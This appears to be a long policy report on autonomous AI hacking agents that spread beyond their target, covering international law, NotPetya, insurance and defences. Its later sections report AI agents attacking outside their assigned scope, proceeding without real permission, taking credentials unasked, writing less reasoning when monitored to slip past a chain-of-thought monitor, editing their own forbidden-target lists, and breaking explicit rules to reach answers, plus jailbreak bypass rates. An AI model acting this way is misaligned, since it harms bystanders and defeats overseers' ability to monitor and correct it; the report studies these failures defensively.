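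The commission wrote Article 7 for people and institutions, not AI agents, though it seems to fit an agent that disobeys a clear order. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives a simpler reason to hold the state responsible. Autonomous systems are not separate actors in law, because people decide to use them. If a military unit launches one, the operation is attributable to the unit's state even if the unit could not have foreseen the consequences. Article 7 still applies to the humans involved, so the state is also responsible if a colonel launches the agent against the ministry's orders.

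Attribution to the state therefore doesn't depend on why the agent went beyond the target company. Even if an intelligence agency was careful and its agent disobeyed, it could not deny that the operation was the state's, although a tester in the same position might owe the six firms nothing.

The agency's government might instead argue that it had lost control. Article 23 excuses a state from an obligation when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had assumed the risk. A government that launched a self-replicating agent would have trouble denying either.

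Losing control could help a government avoid responsibility if it worked through someone else. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák treats instructions, direction and control as three separate tests. In 1986 the International Court of Justice required a state to have effective control of the particular operation, though the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test for a different purpose. The commission's commentary also excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control. If the agency hired a gang to rob one company and the gang's agent strayed into six others, the government could argue that those six break-ins were not its own, which gives governments a reason to hire gangs for risky operations.

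### Which obligation the spread would breach

Most international lawyers think peacetime spying does not in itself breach international law. The theft from the target may therefore be a crime in the victim's country without being an internationally wrongful act. The outside firms' governments would probably complain about a breach of sovereignty, but states disagree about what counts as one.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Schmitt, is an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) compares this view with states' published positions.

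| Position | The agent only enters machines and copies files | The agent permanently disables machines |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No breach of sovereignty | No breach of sovereignty, though it might break another rule |
| New Zealand | Not necessarily a breach | Possibly a breach, depending on the effects |
| Schmitt's account of the prevailing view | Unsettled | Breach |
| France and Iran | Breach | Breach |

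The African Union's 2024 position is also strict, and treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another as unlawful.

A state can breach another state's sovereignty by accident. The Tallinn experts agreed that unintended consequences can amount to a breach, and Haataja applies this to a hypothetical "AI Stuxnet" that works out its own methods. If it caused serious enough damage in a third country, the state that launched it would be responsible even if it did not intend the damage. Schmitt accepts that the law on reasonable mistakes is unsettled, but argues that the state that made the mistake should bear the consequences, particularly when it gave up control over the operation. The separate ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires an intention to coerce, so accidental spread cannot violate it.

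If the presence of the ten stray copies is a continuing breach, the agency's state has a duty to end it, and reporting that the stop command failed would not be enough. The state could reply that the break-ins are over and the copies are only their lasting effect.

The victims' governments also can't simply remove copies from computers in other countries. The servers from which the FBI removed back doors were in the United States. Schmitt thinks that police violate another country's sovereignty if they enter computers there without its consent. An exception for necessity applies even if nobody knows who launched the attack, but only when an essential interest is in grave and imminent danger. A copy inside the controls of a power grid might qualify, but ten copies on office computers would not.

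### The ban on indiscriminate attacks

The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks that strike military and civilian targets without distinction. Under the Tallinn Manual's Rule 105, a cyber weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't direct it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires.

The ban applies only during an armed conflict and only to an "attack", which the manual limits to operations that could be expected to injure people or damage objects. Deleting data isn't an attack under the manual unless it leads to physical harm, though some lawyers disagree. So the ban doesn't cover the intelligence agency's agent while it only copies secrets, however many strangers' machines it enters.

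*Scenario 22*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a state that plants malware in an enemy's air-defence missiles, causing some of them to fly off course and hit towns. The analysis calls this an indiscriminate attack because the result was foreseeable. A commander who releases a destructive, self-spreading agent during a war without reliable limits on it would be in a similar position. The agent might still be lawful if it could damage only military targets, however widely it spread, much as Stuxnet's sabotage code acted only on one arrangement of industrial controllers.

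Before adopting a new weapon, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether it would be unlawful. This check is easier for fixed code than for an agent that may choose a different method on every network.

### The disputed duty of due diligence

In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber operations with serious adverse consequences. France, Germany and the Netherlands broadly agree. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that international law imposes this duty in cyberspace, partly because the UN's version is a voluntary norm.

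The duty could apply to the country that hosts the rented servers, regardless of who launched the agent. If another government reports the attack and the host country does nothing, the host country may be responsible for its own inaction. It would not be responsible for an attack it knew nothing about. Ten copies on scattered office computers may be hard to notice and too minor to trigger the duty.

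### How governments responded to NotPetya

Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano point out in *Limiting Viral Spread* (2021) that both governments objected to how the worm spread. Britain condemned its "indiscriminate design", and the White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. Neither government had to show that Russia wanted to hit companies such as Maersk or Merck.

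The United States imposed sanctions over NotPetya in March 2018, and the European Union did so in 2020. American prosecutors also charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens and has not compensated the victims. Kaminska and colleagues found that no state had formally said NotPetya broke international law. Governments may have been reluctant to commit to a rule that could restrict their own operations. NotPetya is the largest known case of a state's worm spreading beyond its apparent target, and it led to no agreed legal rule against such spread.

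### Merck's insurance claim

The most detailed court ruling on NotPetya came from an insurance dispute. The worm infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total. Merck put the damage at about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication. Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. They argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will.

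In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court rejected this argument. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian accounting company and its customers was not close enough to any military objective. The court didn't have to decide whether Russia was responsible. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could rule.

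One precedent the judges discussed came from the Vietnam War, when a military flare drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon and burned it down. The war exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation, although apparently nobody had aimed it at the plant. If a military AI agent strayed into the six outside firms during a war, they might lose their insurance cover even if nobody meant to hit them. If an intelligence agency was only stealing a company's secrets, an exclusion like the one in Merck's policies probably wouldn't apply.

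Insurers have since written exclusions specifically for cyberattacks. From March 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. The policies must also specify how the parties will attribute an attack and whether cover extends to computers outside the impaired state. One model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association keeps cover for these "bystanding" computers.

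An agent on 40 office machines would hardly impair a state, so this exclusion shouldn't affect the six firms. In a repeat of NotPetya, a company's payout might depend on which version of the clause it had bought. The new wording also makes attribution more important, which may be a problem for companies if governments take eight months to name a culprit.

### Export controls and UN norms

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including Russia but not China, to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2013 it has covered systems that generate, command or deliver *intrusion software*, and some of the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Intrusion software avoids or defeats a computer's protections in order to take or change data or to run instructions from outside. Security researchers complained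 that the rules could apply to ordinary defensive work, so in 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents.

A commercial platform that controls hacking agents might need an export licence. The model inside it is harder to cover, because a general-purpose model isn't specially designed for intrusion. Wassenaar also exempts software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, which would usually include an open-weight model. Export controls limit what leaves a country, so they don't prevent an agency from launching an agent it built itself.

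The UN's norms deal with states' behaviour more directly. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and they should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. None of the norms specifically requires a state to keep an operation within its intended target.

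States did discuss the problem in a later UN working group. Kaminska and colleagues report that the Netherlands warned about operations that their initiators can't control once launched. Early drafts of the group's 2021 report mentioned concern about growing automation and autonomy, but states didn't reach consensus on the point, and it ended up in the chair's separate summary. A permanent UN body called the Global Mechanism took over these discussions in 2026. It also works by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

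Talks on autonomous weapons have proceeded separately. Haataja notes that they have paid little attention to cyber operations, which the American policy on autonomous weapons expressly excludes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest round ended in November without a firm commitment. Even if the talks had produced a treaty, it might not have covered the agency's agent.

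### Proposals for limits on autonomous cyber weapons

The most direct recent proposal came from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included bans on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and on AI systems that can copy themselves without explicit human authorisation. An agreement by that deadline now looks very unlikely. The ban on self-copying might not have covered the agency's agent, because the agency authorised the copying.

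Other proposals are more modest. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) call for the European Union to monitor autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), looks for lessons from cyber diplomacy that could help future talks on military AI.

An older proposal by Kaminska and colleagues may suit the running example best. They suggested a voluntary norm that states should design cyber operations not to inflict damage indiscriminately, with a review before launch. Unlike the ban on indiscriminate attacks, the norm would apply in peacetime. An operation would violate it if its designers hadn't tried to aim the harmful part at a particular system.

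States have a good self-interested reason to accept such limits, since a worm can hit the country that released it. NotPetya infected the Russian oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Others can also use the tools that states build. WannaCry and NotPetya both used an attack method that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Limits on what states build could therefore reduce what criminals later obtain.

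Verification is a serious difficulty because agents, unlike missiles, can be copied in seconds and hidden on an ordinary computer. Kaminska and colleagues propose judging operations after they happen, which is a partial answer. Researchers who studied Stuxnet found limits built into its code, while NotPetya had little to confine its damage. With an AI agent, investigators might find the list of permitted targets on an infected machine, or even orders in plain English, but they couldn't tell from the model's weights whether it was likely to obey. A better norm for agents would therefore require a boundary that the agent can't change, because investigators could look for evidence of one.

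States can also deny responsibility. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* concludes that an attack cannot be attributed to a government solely because part of it was launched from that government's computers. An agent that runs on a popular open-weight model may contain fewer clues to its maker than custom-written malware. Governments still agreed that Russia was behind NotPetya and imposed sanctions without a trial, but they knew Russia's record in Ukraine. An agent that had strayed into six unrelated firms might give them much less evidence.

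Freely available models weaken the case for controlling the technology, because no treaty can recall weights that people have already downloaded. They are a weaker objection to limiting how states use it. States can agree not to release self-spreading agents even if everyone can build one, much as they have banned chemical weapons that rely on widely known chemistry. Such an agreement would not bind anyone who refused to join, and a government might worry that its rivals were cheating.

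### Where the arms-control view fits

In the arms-control view, releasing a badly contained agent is wrong in itself. Misuse is about whom the agency wanted to harm, and loss of control is about whether it can still stop the copies. If the agency doesn't care about the 25 outside machines and never sends a stop command, neither label describes the spread very well, but "indiscriminate" does. A norm about design would also apply before launch, when officials can still decide not to use the agent.

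This view also covers how other governments may react. A third country that finds the agent in its companies' systems may think it was the intended target. International law allows a state to respond with *countermeasures*, which are otherwise unlawful acts, only against a state that has itself broken the law. Schmitt thinks that a mistake about who was responsible would not normally excuse the response. Stray copies of the agent could therefore start a dispute between two governments.

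Rules made for states fit the extortion group poorly. Schmitt notes that criminals who don't act for a state generally cannot commit an internationally wrongful act, however far their agent spreads. The group wouldn't sign a treaty or review its weapons, and it may prefer an agent that spreads widely if more victims mean more ransoms. An agreement between states could affect the group only if governments were willing to arrest its members or shut down its servers. A government that called the group's attack an act of war might also encourage insurers to dispute the victims' claims.

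## Which defence would have stopped it

People argue about labels partly because each one seems to have its own remedy: keeping capable models away from criminals for misuse, better containment for accidents, and models that accept correction for loss of control. If so, a defence built for one label should do little under the others. The running example lets us test this at five points: when the group got the model, when it launched the attack, when the agent left its scope, when the agent copied itself, and when the stop command failed.

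### Refusals, monitoring and restricted access

The safeguards that OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are the most detailed current example of safeguards against misuse. The model refuses most harmful requests, including about nine in ten of those designed to trick it. OpenAI applies a stricter setting to accounts that look risky, which makes Astra refuse a wider range of work that could help either defenders or criminals.

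Monitoring is meant to catch what gets past the refusals. A fast program picks out conversations about hacking, and a slower model decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another detector monitors activity inside the model while it writes and can hold back the text until a second check has run. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that these systems repeatedly flag.

Restricted access limits the most sensitive abilities to people the company has vetted. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build a demonstration attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for security professionals.

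An extortion group that tried to use Astra would therefore have met obstacles at the first two points, though these can be overcome. OpenAI expects criminals to take over trusted users' accounts and to split an attack into harmless-looking requests. Its own automated search found new tricks that got Astra to help with attacks, which it says it then addressed. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Still, 40 copies of an agent working for three days would send the provider many requests, each a chance to notice the attack.

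Restricted access lets the authorised tester in, so in that version of the case the six outside firms would depend for protection on OpenAI's separate monitor for misaligned actions. For some requests from customers' own software, this monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the agent.

The July break-in suggests that these defences can stop more than criminals. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It had built them largely to stop cyber abuse, although this attack involved no abuse by anyone at OpenAI. The company is judging its own product with hindsight, but the claim is plausible, because a filter can block an attack on a stranger's server regardless of who, if anyone, intended it.

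### What is left when the weights are public

Every defence described so far, apart from refusals, requires the developer or a provider to run the model. A model still has its refusals after its weights are published, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that users can often remove them easily. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says this is true no matter how well the model resists trick prompts.

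In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By mid-September its weights were openly available, so restricting access had delayed criminals by a few weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

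Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have found that Z.ai's models refuse even less often. Pogorelec's (2026) *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios and it refused none. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the same result for the previous version, GLM-5.2, in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

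The group gives up some skill. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's scenarios, although that was the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on hacking as the best closed models, whose weights are secret, had six to seven months earlier. In July UK AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tests, so the newer figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

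Defenders can use the stronger closed models during those months to find and repair flaws. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model that hacks as well as Astra would appear in about March or April 2027. That date is a guess, since UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

The lag wouldn't have helped the seven firms in the running example much. Palisade's tests showed that a fairly small open-weight model can already copy itself between weakly protected servers, so those servers are at risk even without a better hacker. The lag helps organisations with good defences more, because today's open-weight models may not yet be able to beat those defences.

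### Refusing the attack or staying in scope

Alignment work can teach a model to refuse to attack anyone for a criminal, which would have protected all 40 machines. It can also teach a model that attacks when told to to stay in scope and stop on command, which would have protected only the 25 machines outside the target. A model may learn one behaviour without the other, and a good refusal score is poor evidence that it will stay in scope once it has agreed to attack.

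Astra's system card includes several tests of the second habit, which OpenAI ran without the outer layer of safeguards.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second AI model that had just blocked a risky command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut instead of its assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
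| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |

The planted shortcut was a second flag, easier to steal than the one in the assigned ExploitGym task. Astra solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of attempts. In all the others it failed and still did not take the shortcut, which is the behaviour we want from an agent that can't find its data inside the target company.

This test provides limited evidence because it had only two planted services. Astra may also have behaved well partly because it suspected a test, since its chain of thought often included speculation about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

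UK AISI got a more worrying result, which OpenAI also published. It simulated hard security challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. This suggests that vague instructions are a large part of the danger and are easy to fix. Astra often considered the scope in its chain of thought before breaking it. In some runs it asked for permission, received only automated replies and went ahead anyway. Astra sometimes noticed that the environment was fake, so UK AISI is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

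When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for login details. In one case, while investigating why a service was sending duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from the service's settings and used it to read messages without asking. This weakness would matter a great deal in a hacking agent, because login details it picks up along the way are an easy route from the target company to its suppliers.

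There is less evidence on the kind of model the extortion group would use, and it is more worrying. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory during a test in which Irregular had forbidden it to. The rule didn't concern other people's computers, but it was clear, and the model broke it to reach correct answers.

Better training would have helped the six firms most if the agent disobeyed a clear order. If the order was vague, a model with some judgement might have paused for clarification. Even if the list of addresses was wrong, it might have treated another company's name on a machine as a warning sign.

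### Whether a weapon should obey its limits

Training a model to attack within limits is uncomfortable because it makes a better weapon. But authorised testers do useful work and need an agent that keeps to the contract. The training also helps bystanders, because criminals and intelligence agencies will have hacking agents whatever more careful developers decide, and an agent that attacks only its target harms fewer people. The proposed norm against indiscriminate cyber operations rests on the same reasoning.

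The case against making agents easier to control is that it would also help criminals, who want reliable control and often lack it. The Rhysida attacker wrote rules for an agent and kept a veto over it, and such supervision takes time. A gang that could trust its agents to stay inside one company and erase every copy on command could run more attacks at once and leave less evidence. The target company gains nothing when an intruding agent obeys its attacker. Developers may also come to treat obedience as a substitute for refusing harmful requests, since obedience is easier to sell.

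The two answers are compatible for a hosted model, because the developer can train it to attack only for vetted users and to stay within the scope those users set.

Open-weight models are a harder case, since criminals can retrain them. A gang will train away refusals because they get in its way, but it has much less reason to train away respect for scope, which reduces its own risk. Respect for scope may therefore be the one habit that survives in criminal use, though a gang that wants as many victims as possible would have more reason to remove it. On balance, the training seems worth supporting. Agents that do ordinary office work need to respect limits too, and developers can hardly teach this to models for legitimate users while keeping it from criminals.

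### Patching, isolation and detection

Ordinary network defence works the same way regardless of why an intruder has arrived. *Patching*, or installing repairs for known flaws, would have blocked part of what the Rhysida attacker achieved, but leaked passwords need a different remedy. The Toronto experiment also showed that repairing one flaw won't stop an agent that can look for others. Keeping up with repairs is difficult too, because the number of newly reported flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, as Chocron and colleagues note.

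AI has also made installing updates promptly a less reliable defence. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a fix before users can install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A firm that installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed.

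*Isolation* limits what an intruder can reach next. The six outside firms could have let the target company connect only to the one or two systems it needed. The operator can also isolate the agent. After the July break-in, OpenAI redesigned its research systems so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet.

That extra layer looks necessary, because a single barrier that held in the spring may not hold against the next model. When OpenAI tested Astra on 22 pieces of software like those in its own internal systems, Astra broke into ten, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into one.

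*Detection* relies on what the agent does, and moving a model's enormous files between machines is fairly conspicuous. Operators can also read the agent's chain of thought, which victims can't see, but this may become less useful. OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted shortcut and checked whether monitors noticed. A monitor that read only the chain of thought missed some of the attacks once Astra knew it was being monitored, because Astra wrote less down. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught them all.

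Someone then has to act on the alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and decided the test didn't need to stop. Under rules it announced in August, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

The same reversal would help with recalling agents. Every hour, each copy of an agent could ask its operator for permission to continue, and shut down if no answer came. The group's ten stray copies would have stopped by themselves. This works only if the agent can't edit the rule the way agents in Toronto edited their list of forbidden machines. A gang might reject the design, because police could end the whole attack by seizing its server.

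### Tracing an agent to its owner's account

When the model is hosted, the fastest way to stop an agent may be to find the account behind it. Investigators plant distinctive content, which Chocron and colleagues call a *canary*, for the agent to read. An authorised body, such as the police, then tells the provider what to look for and roughly when the agent read it, so the provider has to search only a short period of its logs to find the account.

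An unusual reference number is enough if the operator isn't hiding. If a criminal rewrites whatever reaches the model, the investigators use a combination of features, such as the subject and layout of a web page, that a filter can't remove without leaving the agent unable to do its task.

Chocron and colleagues tested this on agents that communicate with people, browse the web and carry out cyber tasks. The simple canaries identified the right session almost every time when nobody tried to evade them, and the second kind kept working despite attempts to disguise the content.

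The method still has practical limits. Investigators must get the agent to read their content and know which providers to ask, and the provider must keep logs and search them honestly. OpenAI promises some customers not to retain their data, so a search for those customers' records might find nothing. In the Hugging Face case, the search would have had to cover OpenAI's own test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

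Tracing can't work against the extortion group, which runs its own copy of the model. It would be more useful against a careless tester who uses a hosted model and hasn't noticed that the agent has strayed.

### The defences at each point

| Point | Misuse safeguards | Alignment work | Network defence and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Restricted access works for a hosted model; nothing works once the weights are public | No effect | No effect |
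| Launching the attack | Refusals, monitoring and bans work fairly well on a hosted model; users can remove an open-weight model's refusals | Training to refuse has the same strengths and weaknesses | Patching and good passwords may stop the first break-in |
| Leaving scope | A provider's monitor may pause the agent | Helps most if the agent disobeyed, somewhat if the order was vague, and little if the list was wrong | **Isolation by the six firms, or a scope check that the agent can't change** |
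| Copying | A provider can cut off the first agent but not copies that run another model | Helps if nobody ordered the copying | **Limits on outgoing connections; alarms for very large transfers** |
| Recall | Closing the account stops copies that use a hosted model | Helps only copies that receive the command | **Owners find and wipe the copies; copies stop when they lose contact** |

In the running example, most of the defences in the first column fail because the extortion group had downloaded its model. Those in the second column depend on training that the group was free to undo, which leaves the defences in the third. Whether safeguards against misuse work depends more on where the model runs than on how people classify the incident.

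The defences that work whether the case is misuse, an accident or a loss of control are mostly the ones the victims run themselves. A supplier that limits its connection to the target company keeps out a criminal's agent, a tester's badly configured agent and a model that ignores its orders. Monitoring by the model's provider can also stop an agent whatever the operator intended, but only if the provider hosts the model.

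Restricted access and refusals only work against misuse, because an honest tester gets past both. Enforced scope lists and copies that stop by default work against accidents, and would also hold back a disobedient agent if they are strong enough. But the operator has to use them, and a regulator can make a security firm do that but not a gang.

Getting the label right matters most after the attack, when people decide what to repair. If the cause was a wrong entry in somebody's address list, the developer won't fix it by retraining the model. Arresting a gang also won't fix a model that ignores clear orders.
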